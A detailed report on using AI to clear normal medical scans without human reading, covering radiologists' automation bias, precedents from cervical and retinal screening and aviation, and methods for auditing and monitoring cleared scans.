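The large screening studies could not have detected deskilling from clearance, because radiologists in AITIC and PRAIM still read every scan. In a proper test, radiologists would read difficult scans with known outcomes unaided, before clearance began and again after many months of it. Researchers would compare their results with those of colleagues whose service had not adopted clearance. If the radiologists' performance had fallen, the researchers would need to retest them after a return to full reading, since Wu's radiologists looked much worse in the first test after AI than three months later.

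## Do clinicians catch AI errors in the scans they still read?

Clinicians often fail to catch AI errors, at least when the AI has missed a cancer. In a small study at the University of Nottingham, experienced breast screening readers found 71% of a set of AI-missed cancers when reading unaided, but only 39% with the AI's output on the screen. They handled false alarms much better. A large experiment with chest X-rays suggests giving each case to either AI or a radiologist rather than to both together. This supports AI clearance, provided radiologists stay as good as they are today.

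### Errors that reach a reader

When radiologists read a scan, they can find a cancer that the AI failed to mark, but they may also trust the AI and pass the scan as normal. No clinician reads the scans that AI clears, so none can notice a cancer on them.

In AITIC, pairs of radiologists with AI support missed 13 cancers that standard reading found. The trial can't show whether the AI's output misled them, because radiologists also miss cancers when they read without AI. To find out, the same radiologists would have to read the same scans with and without AI.

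### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen the scans so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

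| Median or average result | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers that AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 false alarms | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each fixation on the false alarms | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers unaided and five or six with AI. On the false alarms, readers did slightly better with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did with AI, even though the AI had put three marks on the images. The AI gave those marks low scores (35, 35 and 10), which may have reassured the readers.

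A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot. The changes in gaze are small, amounting to about one fixation fewer on a missed cancer over a 25-second read. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched with less effort when the AI failed to mark the right area. That may be so, but such a small change hardly explains why they lost almost half of the cancers they had found before. They may have looked straight at some of them and decided that an unmarked shadow was harmless. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations as occurring on the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract says they occurred on the false alarms.)

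Readers also called fewer scans abnormal in both groups, so part of the fall in sensitivity may have happened because they were stricter in the second round about what they called abnormal. If their strictness had increased by the same amount on the cancers as on the false alarms, median sensitivity would have dropped to about 51%. On this rough estimate, greater strictness explains more than half of the fall, and the missing marks explain the rest.

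The researchers describe the work as a pilot, and it has several limits. All the readers did the unaided round first. Remembering the scans should have helped them in the second round, but the first round could also have taught them to recall fewer patients. The readers had little experience with AI, no patient depended on their decisions, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, a different AI missed 13 of 115 cancers.

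Even sensible reliance on good AI advice will make clinicians less accurate in some cases where the AI is wrong. A clinician who has a faint suspicion, and knows that the AI finds nine cancers in ten, is right to become less suspicious when it marks nothing. This will sometimes lead to a mistake, and a test made up largely of AI errors will include those mistakes but few of the cases where the advice helped. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the AI is right but works poorly when a cancer lies outside those areas.

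### Does experience protect readers?

An earlier experiment suggested that it helps, but not enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

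| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare radiologists' accuracy after wrong advice with their accuracy after right advice. The radiologists did not read the mammograms without advice, so their unaided accuracy is unknown.

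*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than the others to follow an AI suggestion that made a scan look worse than it was, but that radiologists at every level were equally likely to follow one that made it look better than it was.

Later work fits this pattern. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The three least experienced were certain that a spot was normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when AI had wrongly marked it as an aneurysm. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 either way. AI also helped the least experienced readers find more aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

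The researchers chose scans on which the AI had raised false alarms or made correct findings, not scans on which it had missed something. But many of the radiologists said they trusted the AI to be sensitive and worried little about what it might miss. Experienced readers with that attitude would confidently dismiss false alarms but still miss what the AI missed, as the Nottingham readers did.

Clinicians may follow an AI error even when they have read the scan correctly. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had put a case in the right BI-RADS category still changed their recommended management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. Training in AI literacy may not prevent this. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians who had received such training.

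### 117,063 scans for lung clots

Experiments can exaggerate radiologists' deference to AI by making its errors common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead followed 389 radiologists in their daily work at an American health system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it found a clot and 97% of the time when it found none.

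Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings for clots in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, since they had no independent record of which patients had clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

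The 3% disagreement on negative scans shows that radiologists do overrule AI when it finds nothing. A small group of patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not. On 54% of those later scans, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist's first diagnosis might have been wrong, or treatment might have dissolved the clot.

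### The case for dividing the work

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that a hospital could stop giving radiologists AI advice if they handle it badly. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities for each condition with some X-rays but not others. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the patient's history did.

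The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. They used the formula

log-odds with AI = *b* × *A* + *d* × *H*

Here *H* is the log-odds of disease that the radiologist would give without AI, and *A* is the strength of the AI's evidence, also on a log scale. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the reader counts in *A* only what the AI adds to their own reading. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

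Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. An ideal reader would raise the estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it to only 35%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the probability of that condition at 50%. The AI then puts it at 30%. If the AI would normally give a higher probability for the same shadow when the condition is present, its 30% is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent would instead take the 30% as support, because it is well above 10%. When the AI's probability was between 20%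 and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where the ideal reader would have lowered them.

As a result, AI advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Even where the advice helped, AI alone did better than a radiologist with AI. For airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, the best policy was to leave about half of the cases to AI alone, even when missing an opacity would be very harmful. Most of the rest went to radiologists who did not see the AI's output.

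These radiologists gave AI too little weight, whereas the Nottingham readers appeared to give it too much. The two findings are compatible, because a reader can underuse good advice on average and still be misled when it is wrong. The form of the advice also differed, since a missing mark can affect where a reader looks, while readers weigh a probability after looking.

Other analyses broadly support the finding of neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds it in a separate experiment and in the radiologists' data. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used a wider set of findings from the experiment with radiologists and calculated that average accuracy was 90.6% with AI and 90.1% without it, a small gain given that the AI outperformed most of the radiologists.

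Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. RSNA (2025) quotes Rajpurkar saying radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". In one of their models, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

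### What the argument leaves out

The experiment supports clearance fairly well on accuracy. AI did best alone on the cases where it was most confident that nothing was wrong, which are the ones a service would let it clear. People may also put less effort into checking such cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that participants in a fact-checking experiment tried less hard when the AI was confident.

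The radiology experiment assigned one condition at a time, and an AI that rules out airspace opacity with high confidence may be unable to detect a broken rib. The experiment also measured accuracy as agreement with five chest radiologists, who could all have overlooked the same tumour.

The advice to hide AI output from radiologists on the scans that AI has not cleared is harder to accept for mammograms. In AITIC, radiologists found more cancers in those scans when they had AI support. The chest X-ray experiment used CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, and gave radiologists probabilities instead of marks on the image. Its results may not apply to a newer product that shows radiologists where to look.

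A larger gap is whether radiologists would read uncertain cases equally well once AI had taken the easy ones. Agarwal and colleagues assumed they would when calculating the best division of cases, but had measured radiologists' skill only while they were reading both kinds. The Swedish study suggests that skill might not stay the same, since radiologists recalled far more healthy women from a list where half the women had cancer. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test how radiologists would read after several years of dividing the work with AI, and they leave training and longer-run effects to future research.

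A decline in radiologists' skill would seriously weaken the policy, because it relies on them alone for the cases that AI finds hardest. But dividing the work might protect their skill, because they would keep practising on difficult scans without AI. The assumption that their skill stays constant could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### What a human check is worth now

The value of a radiologist's check depends on whether they see the AI's result first. One radiologist reading AITIC's 19,917 cleared mammograms without seeing the AI's result would probably have found about six of the 11 known cancers in them. A radiologist who knew that the AI had classified the scans as normal would have found about three, or one for every 6,000 scans, if their performance had dropped by the same proportion as that of the Nottingham readers.

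In PRAIM, the large German study, the detection rate on scans labelled normal was 56% as high when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer as when neither did. The figure in Nottingham was 55%. The match is partly luck, because PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use the viewer and may have used it more for easier scans.

A service that now has a radiologist sign off mammograms already labelled normal would therefore detect roughly three fewer cancers per 20,000 scans if it switched to AI clearance. If it instead hid the label until the radiologist had decided, it could detect about three more than it does now. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane describes reading the scan before opening the AI output as the least demanding protection available against anchoring on the AI's answer. It takes longer than a quick signature, though, since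 PRAIM's radiologists spent almost twice as long on scans without a label as on those labelled normal.

Radiologists who check scans the AI has cleared catch far more of its misses where disease is common. In the American lung clot scans, radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 3 of every 100 that the AI had called clear. Even if only half of those diagnoses were right, the radiologists would have caught about 90 times as many AI misses per scan as a radiologist signing off AITIC's cleared mammograms.

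## What happened when machines took over routine cases in other fields?

Cervical screening is the nearest precedent for autonomous clearance. When England began testing samples for a virus first, the number of slides that laboratory staff read fell by about 85%. In a pilot of the new system, staff called more slides abnormal and were right about as often. But many staff left, and laboratories now struggle to fill posts. No published study appears to have tested whether the remaining readers' skill changed in the years after the switch. Aviation and diabetic eye screening are weaker precedents.

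### Slides that a machine filed unread

In a smear test, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix. Laboratory staff called screeners then search a slide of these cells under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved a machine called AutoPap to do the first check of these slides, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. That was twenty years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR to diagnose eye disease on its own. AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. Laboratories could report the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative and archive them without anyone looking at them, according to *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011).

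The MAVARIC trial in Greater Manchester tested automated reading of cervical screening slides. Staff read 48,271 slides both in the ordinary way and with one of two machines, which picked out 10 or 22 spots on each slide for the screener to check. With a machine's help, screeners read 60–80% more slides a day but found 8% fewer lesions graded CIN2 or worse, which are mostly precancers that doctors treat to prevent cancer. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells, but the screener had not recognised them.

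FocalPoint did better when it worked alone. It marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides contained only 3.1% of the detected lesions, or roughly 1 lesion for every 500 slides filed. On routine screening samples, it missed fewer than 1% of lesions. Kitchener and colleagues advised against machine-assisted reading but thought that filing slides unread deserved further consideration. The result is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' argument for dividing chest X-rays between AI and radiologists instead of having them work together on each one.

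The trial did not test how screeners perform after years without the easiest slides. The screeners said assisted reading was more monotonous than ordinary reading, but they did both throughout the trial.

The NHS approved the filing option after MAVARIC, according to a company announcement in LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. Wales began using FocalPoint in October 2012, and Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, followed the Welsh programme's results over 17 years. A close proxy for reader accuracy is the share of women referred with high-grade cell changes whose biopsy confirmed CIN2 or worse. That share averaged about 85% at its peak in 2010/11 and about 82% some years after FocalPoint arrived, and the gaps between laboratories widened.

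A fall like this could mean that screeners had become more willing to call slides abnormal, as the prevalence effect predicts. But Wales also merged its laboratories into four in 2012/13 and stopped inviting women under 25 in 2013. Castanon dates the start of the fall to the mergers. The figure also leaves out abnormal slides that screeners passed as normal, so it can't show whether they missed more of them.

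### From 3.2 million slides to 479,000

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers, and a laboratory test can detect it in the same sample of cells. Since December 2019, England has tested every sample for HPV first, and screeners look at the cells only if the test is positive. If it is negative, the woman gets a normal result, which the laboratory can release automatically under *Cervical screening*, the NHS guidance for laboratories.

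Public Health England's *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories* (2016) gives the number of slides and laboratories before the change. The Institute of Biomedical Science's position paper *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026) gives an estimate of the current number of slides. NHS Digital's *Section 2*, part of the official statistics for 2023–24, gives the number of abnormal results.

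| England | Before HPV-first testing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slides read per year | 3.2 million (2014–15) | about 479,000 (2023–24) |
| Laboratories | 59 (2016) | 8 (2020) |
| Share of slides abnormal | about 7% (2008–09) | about 30% (2023–24) |

This is a bigger change than in AITIC, the Spanish breast screening trial, where AI cleared 64% of scans. The odds that a slide was abnormal also rose more, about sixfold compared with 2.8 times for cancer in AITIC. If removing normal cases disturbs readers' judgement, the effect should be easier to see in cervical screening than in breast screening.

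### Did screeners' judgement shift?

*Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) compared results from the old and new cervical screening systems, which six English laboratories ran side by side from 2013 to 2016. The same staff read slides under both. In the old system, they did not know which women had HPV, and the great majority of slides were normal. In the new system, they read only slides from women they knew had HPV, and a third of those slides were abnormal.

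| | Old system, HPV result unknown | New system, HPV known to be present |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 931,539 | 403,269 |
| Referred with borderline changes, per 1,000 women | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| Referred with low-grade changes, per 1,000 | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| Referred with high-grade changes, per 1,000 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| CIN2 or worse found, per 1,000 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Examinations for borderline changes that found it | 21% | 22% |
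| Examinations for low-grade changes that found it | 15% | 18% |
| Examinations for high-grade changes that found it | 87% | 89% |

Staff called more slides abnormal under the new system, mostly by reporting more borderline changes, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. About 4 extra referrals per 1,000 women led to about 2 extra lesions being found, a slightly higher proportion than for referrals in general. If staff had only lowered their criterion, the extra referrals should have been false alarms more often than the rest. Knowing that a woman has HPV doesn't tell a screener which HPV-positive slides are abnormal, so a likely explanation is that staff searched these slides more carefully. Rebolj and colleagues add that some of the extra lesions would have been found at a later test anyway.

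Among women aged 50 to 64, high-grade reports became less common, and the share that proved correct rose from 71% to 83%. Rebolj and colleagues suggest that knowing about the HPV infection helps screeners tell precancer from harmless changes due to ageing. Part of the improvement may come from the HPV test itself, because under the old system doctors also examined women with high-grade changes who did not have HPV, and many of those reports may have been false alarms.

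Four of the six laboratories tended to report more abnormalities under the new system, and the difference lasted throughout the pilot's first screening round. The other two showed a smaller increase or none, and the researchers could not explain why. They also cite a study of ten Italian centres in which staff called from 20% to 57% of HPV-positive women's slides abnormal. A national average could therefore hide large shifts in individual laboratories.

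The pilot is good evidence of how readers behave when they switch to a list with far more disease. It does not test for deskilling, because the same staff kept reading ordinary slides from 70% of the women. They stopped reading those slides when the whole country switched.

### What nobody measured after 2019

National statistics since the switch do not establish whether screeners became less accurate. In 2016/17, biopsies confirmed 76.7% to 92.3% of high-grade referrals, depending on the English laboratory, with the most extreme laboratories excluded. In 2023–24, the range was 66.5% to 89.1% across all eight laboratories. HPV vaccination has meanwhile made precancer rarer in young women, which would lower the share confirmed even if screeners were just as accurate as before.

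The mergers also made poor performance harder to spot. The programme used to investigate laboratories whose results fell outside the range of most others. NHS Digital says eight laboratories are too few to set such a range, so the programme has stopped using this standard while it looks for another method.

Better data may already exist. NHS guidance requires laboratories to calculate each screener's sensitivity, using abnormal slides that a colleague picks up in a quick second look. The laboratories expect screeners to catch more than 95% of high-grade slides. Everyone who reports slides must also take part in an external skills test. Researchers could compare these results from before and after 2019, but nobody appears to have published this.

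Saeed-Chesterman (2025), a doctor writing for the Royal College of Pathologists, warns that staff may become less expert at diagnosing high-grade abnormalities because vaccination means they see fewer of them. This is almost the opposite of the reason radiologists give for worrying about skill. The article offers no measurements and does not suggest that readers need normal slides to maintain their skills.

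### Readers with plenty of practice, and too few of them

According to NHS Digital's *Appendix J*, laboratories had trouble keeping and recruiting staff before the new system arrived because everyone knew that the work would shrink and move to fewer sites. From 2016–17 onwards, women waited longer for results. To reduce the backlog, the programme brought HPV-first testing forward in some laboratories. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Calling all cytology screeners* invited screeners who were no longer needed to retrain as mammographers, who take breast X-rays, because breast screening also had a staffing crisis.

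The screeners who stayed get plenty of practice. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (2024) covered all 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales, which read 548,224 slides a year. Roughly 150 to 165 people did the first readings, averaging about 3,300 to 3,700 slides each, more than twice the NHS minimum of 1,500. At the current English rate, about 1,000 of each person's slides would be abnormal. Under the old system, a screener would have had to read around 15,000 slides to see that many.

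This resembles the breast screening service that keeps 15 of its 40 readers after clearance. Each remaining reader sees more difficult cases than before, but the service has little spare capacity. The survey found 60 vacancies, and IBMS puts the total at 426 posts. At least 20 of 76 cytology screeners were due to retire within five years, as were 16 of the 42 consultant biomedical scientists, who report abnormal slides. Laboratories said they could no longer recruit senior staff and had to train their own. Yet four of the laboratories that train junior pathologists did not have enough capacity to do so.

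The 11 laboratories can no longer go back to having screeners read every sample at short notice. They receive 3.84 million samples a year. The NHS guidance gives an older planning rate of five slides an hour, or 5,500 slides per screener a year. At that rate, reading every sample would take about 700 screeners, more than four times the current number. Modern slides are quicker to read, but not by enough for the current screeners to read them all.

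The shortage has become an argument for more automation. IBMS wants the NHS to introduce AI-assisted reading under controlled conditions, with staff still responsible for every result. It cites a model in which AI cuts the average time per slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. The model assumes that readers would be just as accurate with AI, but MAVARIC found that they were not as accurate with an earlier generation of machines. Dutch researchers have also studied computer assistance as a remedy for staff shortages, in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024).

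### From cells to scans

The results on accuracy apply only partly to radiology. An HPV test detects the cause of the disease, while AI and radiologists look for signs of disease in the same image. AI and a radiologist may both miss a tumour because it is faint, but an HPV test doesn't depend on how the cells look. The test is also more sensitive than a human reading, so removing the human check from negative samples leads to few additional missed cases.

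Reader errors also do less harm in cervical screening than in breast screening. In the English pilot, about 28% of the HPV-positive women who turned out to have CIN2 or worse had slides that staff initially passed as normal. The programme found these lesions because it recalls HPV-positive women with normal slides after 12 months, and again a year later if the virus persists. Cancer usually takes at least ten years to develop after infection. In English breast screening, a woman whose scan AI flags but radiologists pass as normal would ordinarily wait three years for her next one, so a loss of skill would do more harm there.

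The staffing problems depend less on biology, so they could more easily recur. Cytology screeners mainly read slides, but screen reading is a small part of a breast radiologist's job, so few radiologists would lose their jobs if AI cleared most scans. A service could still lose its screen readers gradually as they moved to other work or retired, and it might find them hard to replace. As in England, this could begin when a service announces its plans, before AI has cleared any scans.

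### Retinal photographs in Scotland

Scotland has run a national programme to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes since 2003, according to Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston's *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (2015). *Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases* describes how people originally graded the photographs at three levels. A trainee decided whether there was any disease, a trained screener decided whether the patient might need laser treatment, and an eye doctor confirmed the screener's decision. For more than a decade, software has done the trainee's task of filtering out images without disease.

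Evaluations of automated grading have concentrated on its accuracy and cost. In one project, human graders were more accurate, but each extra case they detected cost £4,000. Goatman, Charnley and colleagues ran a grading system on images from 8,271 screening visits in South London and had experts settle its disagreements with human graders (*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, 2011). Neither study tracked the human graders' accuracy over time, and no one appears to have published a comparison of Scottish graders before and after the software was introduced.

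In the older Scottish system, trainees removed most of the normal images and passed the rest to trained screeners and eye doctors. Relying on experts who mainly see cases that someone else has found suspicious is therefore not new in medicine. But those experts may have learned what a healthy retina looks like while doing the trainee's job. If software does that job, new graders need another way to learn it.

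Retinal grading is also a narrower task than reading a chest X-ray, since the programme looks for signs of one disease in people with diabetes. Mistakes have less time to cause harm because, under *Grading diabetic retinopathy (DR) using the Scottish grading protocol*, a person with no visible disease has new photographs after 12 months. Breast screening is closer to retinal grading, as it also looks for one disease, but the gap between screens is longer.

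### Airline pilots without the autopilot

Airline pilots leave much of their flying to automation but must be ready to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were mostly still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. This differs somewhat from Bainbridge's 1983 warning that physical skills would deteriorate too.

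Reading a scan is little like handling an aircraft's controls. Systematically searching an image is somewhat like scanning instruments, which the pilots still did well. Deciding whether a shadow matters, or noticing that the AI has marked the wrong spot, is more like working out the aircraft's position or recognising that an instrument has failed. If the comparison holds, radiologists' judgement is more likely to decline than their search technique.

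Radiologists who read the scans AI hasn't cleared would still make difficult judgements all day, whereas automation had taken over whole stretches of the pilots' flying, including the thinking. Pilots whose minds wandered more while it was on did worse at the thinking tasks. Their situation is closer to that of a radiologist who signs off one AI result after another. The study also didn't test the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so it can't show how much of their difficulty was a loss of skill.

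## How can errors be found in scans nobody reads, and skill be kept up?

A service can look for errors in cleared scans by having clinicians reread a sample, by waiting for missed disease to appear, or by watching the AI's scores for changes. Only rereading can find a particular missed tumour promptly, and in breast screening clinicians would have to reread thousands of scans to find one. Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, can return a site to full reading automatically, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it. To stay in practice, readers could read every scan without AI on some days. Doing this one day in ten would give up about a tenth of the reading time that clearance saves, and would also check the AI.

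### No report to disagree with

Radiology departments normally look for mistakes by comparing one person's report with a colleague's later opinion. Nash and colleagues point out that these discrepancy audits are impossible when no radiologist wrote a report. In the workflow they propose for chest X-rays, the doctor who requested the scan could still ask a radiologist to look at it, which would help when the patient's symptoms don't fit a normal result. Breast screening lacks this safeguard because the women have no symptoms and no other doctor looks at the images.

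Incident reports come much later, because a patient has to fall ill, someone has to look up the old scan and notice the tumour, and that person has to report it as an AI error. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports are enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

Services that want better monitoring have few examples to copy. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes most monitoring of radiology AI as manual and reactive, and often dependent on knowing the right answer for each scan. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own algorithms. They found few practical accounts from elsewhere.

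### What 1,200 clean scans show

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has cleared. Suppose they check 1,200 and find no misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.25%. The radiologists can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1 in 400. The table applies the same calculation to the miss rates in three large studies.

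| True miss rate among cleared scans | Chance that 1,200 scans show no miss | Clean scans needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (NHS chest X-ray trial) | 5% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,800 (AITIC, mammograms) | 51% | 5,400 |
| 1 in 5,800 (PRAIM, mammograms) | 81% | 17,400 |

An audit of this size is useful for hospital chest X-rays but of little use for mammograms, because an AI with AITIC's miss rate would pass it about half the time.

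Detecting whether an AI has become worse requires auditing even more scans. At AITIC's rates, AI in the invented service described earlier, which screens 100,000 women a year, would clear about 63,600 scans and miss about 35 cancers that standard reading would have caught. An audit of 5% of the cleared scans would contain about two of those cancers in an average year, or three or four if the miss rate doubled. If the service investigated whenever it found five or more, it would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would detect a doubling only 28% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it within a year, the service would need to audit about 16,500 scans, a quarter of those cleared.

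These calculations assume that the auditors find every cancer that standard reading would have found. A single radiologist would probably find only about half of those cancers, and fewer if told that AI had cleared the scans as normal. If auditors catch only half of the missed cancers, finding none in 1,200 scans rules out a miss rate above 0.5%, rather than above 0.25%.

Auditors may miss a larger share of cancers than readers in the Boston clinic experiment did, because people miss more when targets are rare. Cancer appeared in about one scan in 100 in that experiment, but might appear in only one in 1,800 cleared mammograms. A service could reduce this effect by mixing the audit scans into ordinary worklists without labelling them. It could also add a few old mammograms with known cancers and see how many the auditors catch. If they catch only 60%, the service can adjust its estimate of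 the miss rate.

Auditors would probably find more misses per hour by concentrating on scans that scored just below the AI's cut-off. But a tumour that the AI doesn't detect at all may get a very low score, so they would still need to check some of the lowest-scoring scans.

### Waiting for the cancer to appear

Interval cancers provide a check on every cleared scan, not just a sample. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in the Netherlands. After two years, the screening programme's records can be linked to the national cancer registry. An expert panel then reviews the earlier mammogram and grades each interval cancer as not visible, present with minimal signs, or missed.

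Sechopoulos and colleagues report that about half of interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram, whereas the figure in the English guidance is about 20%. The figures may differ partly because some reviewers count minimal signs and others don't. A service would do better to compare its figures after AI clearance begins with its own earlier ones, using the same reviewers if possible.

The main drawback is the delay. Sweden's MASAI trial screened its last women in December 2022, and Science Media Centre Spain reported its interval cancer results in January 2026. Women in England wait three years between screens, and the invented service would clear about 190,000 more scans in that time. The records may also be incomplete. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI on NHS mammograms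 and had to add cases to match national figures, because local databases could be missing interval cancers.

A woman's next mammogram offers another chance to find a missed cancer. Among the 115,973 women in Kelly's study, 336 had interval cancers and 789 had cancers found at the next screen. If a radiologist finds a tumour then, a reviewer can go back to the scan that AI cleared. But if the AI clears the second scan too, nobody looks at either. Chest X-ray patients may not have another scan.

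### Watching the scores

Software can monitor the AI's scores from the first day, without knowing who has cancer. Kelly and colleagues showed the need for this when they ran Google's AI silently at two London screening services. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen the thresholds using scans from around 2016, but the trial began in late 2023, and both the scanning machines and the readers had changed. After they adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The second service was still well outside their target, which was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader.

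In London, the thresholds were too cautious. A service using clearance would soon notice this kind of error because its radiologists would have much longer lists. Thresholds that were too lax would make the lists shorter, and busy staff might not question that.

Equipment also varies from place to place. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found differences in image processing, dose and software versions. It did not measure their effect on AI, but in Kelly's older scans, AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model.

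*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct such shifts automatically. Suppose 60% of scans from a familiar machine score below 0.20, but on a new machine 60% score below 0.35. The software treats 0.35 on the new machine as equivalent to 0.20 on the old one, and matches the rest of the scale in the same way. On one unfamiliar make of machine, the correction raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 1.30 to 1.65. About 250 to 500 recent cases were enough for this, and many screening sites collect that many in days.

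The method assumes that cancer is about as common among the new scans as among the old ones. It also keeps the scans in the same order, so it can't repair an AI that has become worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts. A rise in misses might not show up in the scores, since 35 extra misses would be too few to notice among 63,600 cleared scans. Roschewitz and colleagues say services would still need audits that compare the AI with human readers.

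An AI could also do well overall but badly for one group of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking this takes roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group, and two services did not provide enough in eight weeks.

### What ATMON does

ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring, combines several of these checks. The following steps come from two announcements by Vara, not from an independent test.

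1. ATMON sets an operating point for each screening site and monitors it.
2. It tracks changes in the site's mammography hardware.
3. It follows the health of the system and daily performance signals.
4. It watches the site's cancer detection and recall rates.
5. If these signals move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Vara says it built ATMON on seven years of monitoring and has tracked every clinical case since its first in Germany in 2019. In its announcements, Vara doesn't give the limits, how often a site has crossed them, or how quickly ATMON would detect a given fault. The Next Web notes that a notified body assessed the product but that Vara has not said which one. The assessors may have seen unpublished test results.

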